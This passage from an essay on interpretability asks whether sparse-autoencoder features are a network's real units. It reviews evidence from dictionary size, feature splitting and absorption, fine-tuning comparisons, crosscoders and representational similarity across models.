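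This result supports full realism more than the other readings, but only partly and only for some features. The typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the two share a direction but not all the inputs that activate them. Neurons can also be poor units of explanation, like the toy neuron with two meanings. Gemma had no neuron dedicated to "red" and used three neurons that each had several meanings. The transcoder had features that mixed two to four neurons and responded only to "red", so someone who wants to name concepts has reason to prefer the mixtures.

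In TopK transcoders, the features that matched no neuron seemed partly left over from random initialization. Their encoder directions had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, against about zero for neuron features. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features moved far from their starting directions, and a substantial number recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain those features.

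When transcoder training started from the neurons' directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries thus did about equally well on the training objective, which is direct evidence that the objective doesn't settle which units are right. A structuralist or a pragmatist would expect this, but a realist can answer that the loss is too weak a test and that the layer's local responses may be a better one.

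The comparison shows a hint of the reversal a pragmatist predicts. On Gemma 3 4B, transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better, but running the model on only the most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, gave predictions closer to Gemma's. Transcoders were much better at picking out particular two-word phrases. The first contrast isn't quite fair, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to match Gemma's predictions but didn't train the transcoders to do so.

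Archetypal SAEs and parameter decomposition would extend the test. Archetypal SAEs tie each feature to representative points in the training data, which should make the features more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues left these SAEs out of their comparison because they could not get competitive reconstruction on text. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. If it agreed with an SAE, the agreement would be harder to attribute to a shared way of reconstructing activation vectors.

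### How the readings fare

The recurring features favour full realism and perspectivism over the structural reading. If the units were freely exchangeable, half of a dictionary's features should not recur in at least 91 of 95 further runs, with matched features active on the same tokens. The neuron features favour full realism over perspectivism, since a learned dictionary and the network's weights yield the same directions. The stable disagreement between Braun and colleagues' local and combined objectives favours perspectivism over full realism, though less strongly until someone finds a rule that translates between them.

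The features that don't recur count most against perspectivism, because they changed even though the standpoint stayed the same. They also count against full realism, but a realist can more easily attribute the problem to the SAE. The structural reading would gain most if the shared subspace in GPT-2 beat a proper baseline. For now it gains only a little, because spelling features drawn from a long list and leftovers from the starting weights could each explain some of the instability without any exchange of equivalent units.

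None of these comparisons gives the pragmatic reading much support. The low overlap Paulo and Belrose found made it more credible relative to full realism, but L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries are far more stable on the same network, which removes much of that advantage.

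## Dictionaries of increasing size

A larger dictionary produces a different list of features. If full realism is correct, the list should stop changing at some dictionary size, but it has kept changing across the sizes researchers have trained so far, from 512 to 34 million features.

### How features split

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. For the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 text, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third was active on base64 that encodes readable text, which the researchers worked out after noticing that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three covered roughly the same text as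 the single feature in the smallest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

The split between letters and digits follows a real difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a digit is never another digit, and the digit feature gives digits much less weight as the next token. Similarly, a broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose favoured "denominator" and "theorem" as the next word, while a narrower one for machine-learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier". The narrower features therefore track something in the network, but they need not be separate units. If the network's treatment of "the" varied continuously with the subject, features covering different narrow parts of that range would still favour different next words.

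Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser version of that set. This conjecture clearly expresses full realism. But they saw features merge as well as split between dictionaries of different sizes, and described the pattern as more complex than a tree.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

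Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, so the three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. The number of San Francisco features therefore grew about as fast as the number of live features, with no sign of levelling off. However, this is a single case that the researchers picked to illustrate splitting.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how common it was. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need around a billion live features for an even chance of inclusion. A full realist can reasonably answer that nobody has trained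 a large enough dictionary yet, but that means the decisive test cannot be run yet.

### Stitching dictionaries together

A full realist can easily accept that a small dictionary misses concepts that a larger one finds, but has more trouble with splitting, where the same thing is one feature at one size and eleven at another. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated these two cases in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Someone who thinks an SAE can find the network's true features is committed to all three.

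Their first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined dictionary now includes it twice.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues relied on the cosine between decoder directions. On GPT-2, adding a feature from the larger dictionary usually improved reconstruction if its nearest neighbour in the smaller one had a cosine below 0.7, and usually worsened it otherwise. They treated the first kind as new features and the second as refinements. They added new features directly. For refinements, they linked all pairs above the threshold and replaced the smaller dictionary's members of each connected cluster with the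 larger one's. This took them gradually from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288, with reconstruction improving along the way. On Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4, so the share of "new" features isn't comparable between models.

One new feature was active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Adding every new feature from the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature one cut the error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so a little over half of its advantage came from information that the smaller one had missed.

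These experiments also include the baseline needed to test perspectivism, a comparison between dictionaries of the same size. For GPT-2, 94% of features in that comparison had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, and 6% did not. But 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features (43%) had no close counterpart among the smaller dictionary's 768. The difference in size therefore seems to add about 37 percentage points of disagreement, as perspectivists predict.

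However, a full realist would predict almost the same number. If the larger dictionary had kept all 768 old features and filled the remaining space with new ones, exactly half of its features would have no match in the smaller dictionary. A better test would be the share of the smaller dictionary's features that are missing from the larger one, because lengthening a list of true features gives no reason to drop any of them.

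### Breaking features into smaller ones

Some features in the larger dictionary were close to several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty on a blue square falls from 2 to the length of the combined vector, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

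Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The original GPT-2 dictionary had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304, with an average of four active for each original feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

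The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 features. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's direction with its nearest neighbour from a similarly sized ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. They conclude that large dictionaries contain compositions of features already found in smaller ones.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, so the large dictionary's features clearly have a lot in common. But the decomposition leaves out 45% of what distinguishes them. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" together also describe people other than Einstein, so the network presumably needs something more to identify him.

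The resemblance to smaller dictionaries also has two possible explanations. "Scientist" may be a basic unit and "Einstein" a compound, or the network may have units for Einstein, Curie and Darwin whose directions overlap, with "scientist" as their average. A small dictionary would find that average because it has no room for the individuals, and a meta-SAE would find it because it has to summarise them, as one would expect from Bricken and colleagues' conjecture. Leask and colleagues' results therefore show that the dictionaries they tested aren't canonical, but don't show which size comes closer to the network's own units. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

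### Features with holes in them

Splitting can also go wrong when a dictionary has room for every feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features in a hierarchy, where one is present whenever the other is. The word "short" always begins with S, so a dictionary with a feature for "short" and a feature for "starts with S" should use both on that word. But it can activate one fewer feature by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general S feature off. The general feature then appears to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

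They reproduced absorption with four planted features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with exactly four units. When the planted features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the SAE learned one unit that was active for "feature 0 without feature 1" and another whose direction was the sum of the two features' directions. The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square, except that absorption requires no extra places in the dictionary, as colour and shape combinations do, because the narrower feature in a hierarchy already has one. Absorption also reduces the number of active units from two to one, so training a TopK autoencoder also favours it.

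In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that picked out tokens starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". A feature for that word activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear classifier for initial S, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the classifier's direction. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating it had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to eliminate it.

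Absorption is a kind of difference between dictionaries that is awkward for a perspectivist. In the planted example, a short rule translates between the SAE's units and the original ones, since feature 0 is present whenever either of the two related units is active. In a real model, the rule for initial S would have to list every word whose feature had absorbed the letter, and the list would grow with the dictionary. The planted experiment also establishes which description is right, and the SAE's is wrong. Not every split is a defect of this kind, however. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for capital L and lowercase l, and regarded the split as harmless because the two together recover the general category.

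### What the training objective rewards

Absorption and the coloured shapes both suggest that some splitting comes from the sparsity rule and not from the network. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version of this for features that occupy more than one dimension, like the circle of weekdays. Suppose that a feature's values spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and that the dictionary already has $d$ perpendicular directions that span the subspace. These directions are enough to rebuild every value exactly, so a further direction in the same subspace looks redundant. Under an L1 penalty, however, adding one always lowers the average loss, by at least

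$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\lVert c \rVert_1 - 1\big)^2 \Pr(U_c)$$

Here $c$ lists the coordinates of the new direction, $\lVert c \rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\Pr(U_c)$ is the share of inputs whose coordinates have the same signs as those of $c$ and are all large enough to stay nonzero after the penalty shrinks them. Because $\lVert c \rVert_1$ exceeds 1 for every unit direction except the original ones and their opposites, the gain is always positive. The theorem requires the penalty to be weak enough that $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$.

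A two-dimensional example shows where the gain comes from. The input is $(3, 3)$, $\lambda = 1$, and the loss includes half the squared error, as in Dalili and Mahdavi. With the two axes as features, the best strengths are 2 and 2, which give an error term of 1 and a penalty of 4, for a total loss of 5. With a third feature along the diagonal, the best code uses only that feature, at strength 3.24, and the loss falls to 3.74.

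The theorem doesn't prove that training splits such features into many nearly parallel ones. It covers adding one direction to a perpendicular set, with an ideal encoder that finds the best strengths for each input, and Dalili and Mahdavi state that it doesn't cover TopK. The benefit of adding more directions also shrinks quickly. For a circle of radius $r$ with $n$ evenly spaced directions and exact reconstruction, the worst-case sum of strengths is $r/\cos(180^\circ/n)$, which is $2r$ for three directions, $1.08r$ for eight and $1.01r$ for twenty-four. An SAE would therefore keep adding directions to the circle only if they were no more useful elsewhere.

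A second theorem applies to any SAE that can use only $k$ active directions for a $d$-dimensional feature, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions it needs grows at least in proportion to $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. For a three-dimensional feature with one active direction, halving the permitted error quadruples this bound. Once $k$ reaches $d$, no splitting is necessary. In a test with planted subspaces, the sparsity setting produced the fragments, as it had with the planted manifolds. When Dalili and Mahdavi halved the number of active features in a TopK autoencoder from 64 to 32, the number of features that carried most of the reconstruction of a 16-dimensional subspace rose from about 32 to 647, although reconstruction also got worse. For four-dimensional subspaces, that number stayed near 8.

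If the objective causes the splitting, a different objective should reduce it. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced single directions with groups of directions and limited how many groups the SAE could use for each input, with no penalty for using more directions within a group. They prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group. On GPT-2, they measured how often the main features for a letter all fell below a threshold while another feature carried a substantial part of that letter's representation. This happened in 8.7% of cases with groups and in 21.4% with the best of the ordinary SAEs. The groups did slightly worse at preserving GPT-2's predictions.

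Changing only the SAE more than halved this kind of absorption, so continued feature splitting is weaker evidence against full realism than it first appears. An SAE with an L1 penalty would keep dividing a multi-dimensional feature even if the network had a short and definite list of features. But a realist who uses this defence has to accept subspaces as the units, and Dalili and Mahdavi point out that learning a subspace doesn't by itself give meaningful coordinates inside it.

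The borders between groups may be as conventional as the directions. The researchers fixed each group at six directions, and one group in GPT-2 contained days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. With groups of two directions, absorption for families of related words, such as the months, rose from 23.9% to 43.4%.

### Growth when features are curved

An SAE that can always gain a little by dividing a common feature more finely might never get round to the rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. Suppose that the network's feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and that an SAE gives $n_i$ of its $N$ units to it. If the features don't interfere with one another, training amounts to minimising

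$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$. When every feature is a single direction, one unit is enough for it and a second adds nothing. The SAE then finds the $N$ most common features, and a larger dictionary simply extends the list. This is how a full realist would like dictionaries to grow.

Curved features can change the outcome. Suppose feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of dictionary units assigned to it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so an ever larger share of the dictionary goes to finer divisions of common features. In one simulation, Michaud and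 colleagues made only the most common feature curved. A dictionary of 100 million units found 3 million features, and about 97% of its units went to the curved one.

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in real networks, because nobody knows their $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Toy SAEs divided circles and spheres ever more finely, and used thousands of units on some shapes before the loss levelled off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the shapes early. Michaud and colleagues think that if real features vary in this way, curved features may not hinder scaling.

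The frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found gives some further reason for optimism. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the curves for their three dictionaries nearly coincided, so the larger dictionaries found rare concepts about as efficiently as the smallest. If common features had been taking a growing share of the capacity, the larger dictionaries should have been less efficient. The test covered only concepts that a single word expresses, and dictionaries that differed twelvefold in live features. Within that range, the result fits the realist's picture of a lengthening list, though the San Francisco features show that splitting also occurs.

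### Refinement, convergence and the best size

If larger dictionaries refine smaller ones in an orderly way, as a perspectivist might expect, it should be possible to recover a small dictionary from a large one. The meta-SAE has come closest so far. Starting from 49,152 features, it produced something like the dictionary that an ordinary SAE finds at a much smaller size. The stitching experiments also connected dictionaries of neighbouring sizes by small steps. But both methods match decoder directions, which doesn't establish that a short rule translates between the dictionaries. Absorption is also a reason to expect exceptions to any such rule. Bricken and Leask both observed features merging, which rules out the simplest version of orderly refinement, where each broad feature splits into its own narrower ones.

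Researchers can build the order into training with Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. The first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, then a longer part that includes the first must do so, and so on up to the full size. The small dictionary is therefore contained in the large one. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, a Matryoshka SAE preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the best ordinary SAE (99.6% against 99.7% on their scale). Its absorption for families of related words was 46.4%, lower than that of the other ordinary SAEs, but for first letters it did no better than the best of them.

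The activations can evidently be described by an orderly series of descriptions with very little downside. This supports perspectivism as a policy, but it is weak evidence for perspectivism as a claim about networks, because the training procedure imposes the order and dictionaries trained separately don't form such a series.

Structuralists would predict that relations among features become stable as dictionaries grow, even as the features keep splitting. Two observations suggest that they do. Bricken and colleagues placed the features of three dictionaries on one map and found that those for base64 or Arabic script clustered together whatever dictionary they came from. Templeton and colleagues found that nearby features had related meanings in dictionaries of all three sizes. For example, Alcatraz was near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and Yosemite was further out. Both groups judged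 the pattern by eye, and neither measured whether the neighbourhoods changed less from 4 million to 34 million features than from 1 million to 4 million.

Such a measurement would also need to control for reconstruction accuracy, because accurate reconstruction alone makes dictionaries' geometry more alike. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, reconstruction error fell from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.14 at 98,304, so a structuralist should compare dictionaries of different sizes but equal error. None of the studies here did this, and convergence with size remains a prediction.

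The pragmatist's pattern, in which the best size varies with the task, has slightly more direct support. When Leask and colleagues used single features from their GPT-2 dictionaries to classify text in eight datasets, accuracy rose with dictionary size on some datasets and not on others. This is only preliminary evidence that the ranking of sizes changes with the task, because the dictionaries came from one training recipe and a different seed might have changed which size did best on a given dataset.

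## Comparisons between networks: after fine-tuning, and when trained separately

The experiments so far changed the dictionary and kept the network the same, but researchers can also change the network and see what survives. This evidence is less direct because the readings are claims about what a single network contains, and none of them entails that two networks have anything in common. Still, if features are real units, most of them should survive a small change to the network. Bricken and colleagues also took similar features in separately trained models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. A structuralist would expect the relations between units to survive such changes better than the units themselves.

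### Raw activations and sparse codes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on new, usually more specific data. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) took a version of Gemma 3 1B that Google had already tuned to follow instructions and fine-tuned it separately on four tasks. One was MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Chopra ran the same 100 test examples through the model before and after fine-tuning and compared each token's two activation vectors. Chopra also passed both vectors through an SAE trained on the original model and compared the two sparse codes.

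After 2,000 MultiNLI training examples, the average cosine at layer 22 was still 0.960 for the raw activations, but only 0.557 for the codes from a dictionary of 262,144 features. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.509 for the codes.) The figures were 0.968 and 0.708 after training on arithmetic word problems, and 0.980 and 0.707 after training on harmful requests. The gap was smaller in early layers. At layer 7, the MultiNLI figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

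Chopra concludes that fine-tuning barely disturbs the geometry of the activations but substantially changes the features underneath. The raw cosine compares an input's activation vector before fine-tuning with its vector afterward, and it can stay high while the relations among inputs change completely. Since it doesn't measure relations among inputs or features, it can't show that relations stay intact while units are replaced, which is what a structuralist would seemingly predict.

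If all of a layer's activation vectors share a large common component, the average cosine between old and new vectors can be high even when fine-tuning has changed how the inputs relate to each other. For example, three inputs might produce the vectors $(5, -1)$, $(5, 0)$ and $(5, 1)$ before fine-tuning, and $(5, 1)$, $(5, -2)$ and $(5, 1)$ afterwards. The average cosine is 0.95, but the second input has moved from halfway between the other two to far from both, and the first and third now coincide. Chopra didn't remove any common component before computing the raw cosines. The SAE subtracts a learned offset before it computes a code, so the raw cosines and the cosines between codes don't start from the same vectors.

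A cosine of 0.96 is also consistent with a sizeable change. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector.

The codes can exaggerate small shifts. This experiment used JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature drops to zero as soon as its signal falls below its threshold. For example, if two features have a threshold of 1 and fine-tuning moves their signals from 1.05 and 0.95 to 0.95 and 1.05, the signals before and after have a cosine of 0.995, but the codes, $(1.05, 0)$ and $(0, 1.05)$, have a cosine of zero. Comparing codes also treats all features as equally different. With about 230 features per dimension, many will probably point in similar directions, and if one narrow feature replaces a near-duplicate, the code changes a lot while the rebuilt vector hardly moves.

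Chopra could measure how much of the drop comes from these effects by adding random vectors, matched in size to the fine-tuning shifts, to the original activations and checking how far the code cosine falls. The paper doesn't include this baseline or report how well the SAE reconstructs the activations after fine-tuning.

Even with a perfect control, this experiment wouldn't be evidence for the structural reading. Chopra froze the dictionary, so the list of features could not change. At most, the experiment shows that the fine-tuned model uses those features differently on the same text, which a full realist would expect of a model that has learned a new task.

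We might learn more about the features from how the changes are distributed than from their total size. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical problems and applied the same SAE to the model before and after. A hundred features accounted for 25% of the total change, while the change in the raw activations was spread more evenly over their dimensions. Zeroing the most-changed features quickly ruined the model's mathematics, but zeroing random features did not.

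This does not by itself show that SAE features are closer to the model's own units than the raw dimensions are. A sparse code concentrates activity in a few features by design, so changes in activity will tend to be concentrated too. Random features are also inactive on most inputs, so removing them is harmless. A fairer test would compare the most-changed features with equally active ones that changed little.

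### When fine-tuning changes the geometry

To find out whether relations among inputs survive, researchers need a score that compares whole sets of inputs. The most common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table with one row per input, holding its activation vector in the first network, and let $Y$ be the same table for the second network. After subtracting the average row from each table, which removes any common component, the linear version of the score is

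$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the cosine between two lists of similarities, one for each network, which cover every pair of inputs. A score of 1 means that the two lists are proportional, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either activation space makes no difference. For the three inputs in the example above, CKA is 0, even though the average raw cosine is 0.95.

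In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used CKA on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They fine-tuned its image encoder to classify photographs, and applied a frozen TopK SAE, trained on the original model, to every version. The table gives their results for three fine-tuning methods.

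| Version of the model | CKA with the original | Variance left unexplained by the frozen SAE | Original features preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 22% | 100% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 19% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 65% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on moving the activations | 1.00 | 23% | 67% |

Standard fine-tuning clearly changed the geometry here, so Chopra's high cosines don't show that fine-tuning preserves it in general. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models, tasks and measures. The CKA of Chopra's activations could be high or low.

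Morelli and colleagues say that standard fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts. The frozen SAE can't establish this, because it leaves more than 100% of the variance unexplained, which means that its output approximates the activations less accurately than a constant vector would. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activation space, the frozen SAE would have failed just as badly, even though a retrained SAE could have found every old feature in a new direction. The low CKA rules out a pure rotation, but some of the "erased" concepts may still have moved rather than disappeared.

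The last row of the table comes closest to the pattern a structuralist predicts. The geometry stayed almost the same and the SAE still worked, but a third of the features changed. However, the researchers imposed that stability through the penalty, which held the activations close to their original positions. A TopK code is also sensitive to small shifts, because a feature just inside the top $k$ can swap places with one just outside it. This is good evidence that feature overlap can fall by a third with little change in the network, which is a reason for caution about the overlap figures in the other rows.

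### Frozen, retrained and shared dictionaries

Earlier work with frozen dictionaries was more encouraging. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The chat model predicted text almost as well with reconstructions from the base model's SAE as with those from its own. But the base model's SAE used more active features per token (126 against 101) and explained less of the variance (61% against 69%).

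The same experiment worked on a small Qwen model but failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual. In most of their tests, Kissane and colleagues also had to leave out exceptionally large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. Chopra cites this work as evidence that dictionaries are fragile under fine-tuning, although Kissane and colleagues mainly found that they usually transfer.

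If a frozen dictionary transfers, the old list of features is still good enough to describe the new activations. A fresh training run on the chat model might still produce a different list, and Kissane and colleagues left the comparison of individual features to later work. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes its frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system for measuring how a model changes, and this description fits any frozen SAE. Such an SAE can measure change along the old directions but can't add a direction for something new, and its success doesn't show that those directions belong to the network itself.

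A retrained dictionary can reveal new features. But two training runs on the same network already produce different features, so the comparison needs a baseline of several runs on the base model alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting from the old dictionary. Kissane and colleagues did this by training their base SAE on another 5 million tokens, which made it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. However, a dictionary that starts from the old features may keep them only because the training objective doesn't penalize keeping them.

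A crosscoder avoids having to match features afterwards by learning one dictionary for two networks at once. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Each input gets a single list of strengths $f_j(x)$, and each feature has two decoder directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}} + b^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\mathrm{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} + b^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

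If a feature's direction for the base model shrinks to zero length, the feature contributes only to the chat model, and it seems natural to conclude that fine-tuning created it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion is often wrong. The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose that both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1 at strength 1. A single shared feature has a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. Two separate features, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction, have a total penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. Because the penalties are equal, training can split a shared concept into two features that each seem to belong to only one model. Minder and colleagues found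 pairs of this kind whose directions were identical. The penalty can also shrink a weak base direction to zero, just as it makes weak features disappear from an ordinary SAE.

To detect such errors, they took each apparently new feature's direction in the chat model and found the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. The ratio should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Their L1 crosscoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 apparently new features, and tests of this kind showed that most were also present in the base model.

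The problem almost disappeared with BatchTopK, a sparsity rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs and does not penalize length. Under this rule, two features for one concept take up two of the limited places, so training favors a single shared feature.

Different sparsity rules again produced different results, but researchers could check these against the base model's activations, and the L1 crosscoder had misclassified many of its features. The disagreement therefore supports perspectivism less than a perspectivist might hope. Minder and colleagues' test determines whether a direction is present in the base model's activity, but not whether that direction is one of the model's units.

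Crosscoders also tend to find shared features because sharing is efficient. To counter this bias, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which applies the method to models with different architectures, reserves 10% of the dictionary for features with the same direction in both models. These features should absorb most of what the models have in common, leaving the rest of the dictionary free to capture differences.

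*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which concerns narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK because of the errors that Minder and colleagues traced to the L1 penalty. It also points out that nothing in a standard crosscoder's training forces a feature to belong to only one model. Researchers decide afterwards whether to count a feature as shared by comparing the lengths of its two directions. The proportion of features counted as shared therefore depends on the crosscoder's design and the threshold researchers choose, so it is not a neutral measure of how much the two networks have in common.

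### Separately trained networks

A chat model is fine-tuned from its base model's weights, so their directions can be compared directly. Two networks trained from different starting points have unrelated axes and may also have different numbers of dimensions. The cosine between a feature in one and a feature in the other is then meaningless, or undefined if the numbers of dimensions differ, until someone supplies a map between the two spaces.

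Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between the activations of two language models of different sizes, and used it to transfer the weights of an SAE from one to the other. Small and large models had very similar activation spaces by this test, and starting from a small model's SAE reduced the compute needed to train one for a larger model by up to 50%. Some kinds of feature transferred differently from others, but certain features with a clear function kept their roles.

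The result is good evidence that the two spaces correspond, but it doesn't favour the SAE's features over other directions. If an affine map carries one space accurately onto another, it carries every direction in that space. It would transfer the small dictionary P from the opening example just as well as its rival Q. A full realist would need to show that SAE features transfer better than other directions that reconstruct the activations equally well. Chen and colleagues found that some kinds of feature transfer better than others, so the map isn't equally good everywhere, and such a comparison could be informative.

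Researchers can also compare how networks arrange inputs, as CKA does, without identifying features. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used such comparisons to argue for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and found that the more capable the models were, the more similarly they arranged the items.

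### What chance agreement explains

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger networks would look more similar even if they had nothing in common. One is that larger networks have more dimensions, and unrelated sets of vectors have a substantial CKA by chance when there are many dimensions and few inputs. For two independent sets of random vectors, with $n$ inputs and $d$ equally variable dimensions in each set, the score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. This is about 0.5 when $d = n$ and about 0.89 when $d = 8n$, the highest ratio in the benchmark. Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, which lowers the score, but it still tends to rise with network size.

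The other reason is the number of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other, so researchers usually try all pairs and report the best score. Deeper networks have more pairs to try, so there are more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many such shuffles. They then set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. For example, if that score is 0.5, an observed 0.6 becomes $(0.6 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.2$.

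They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Several other global measures also lost their trend.

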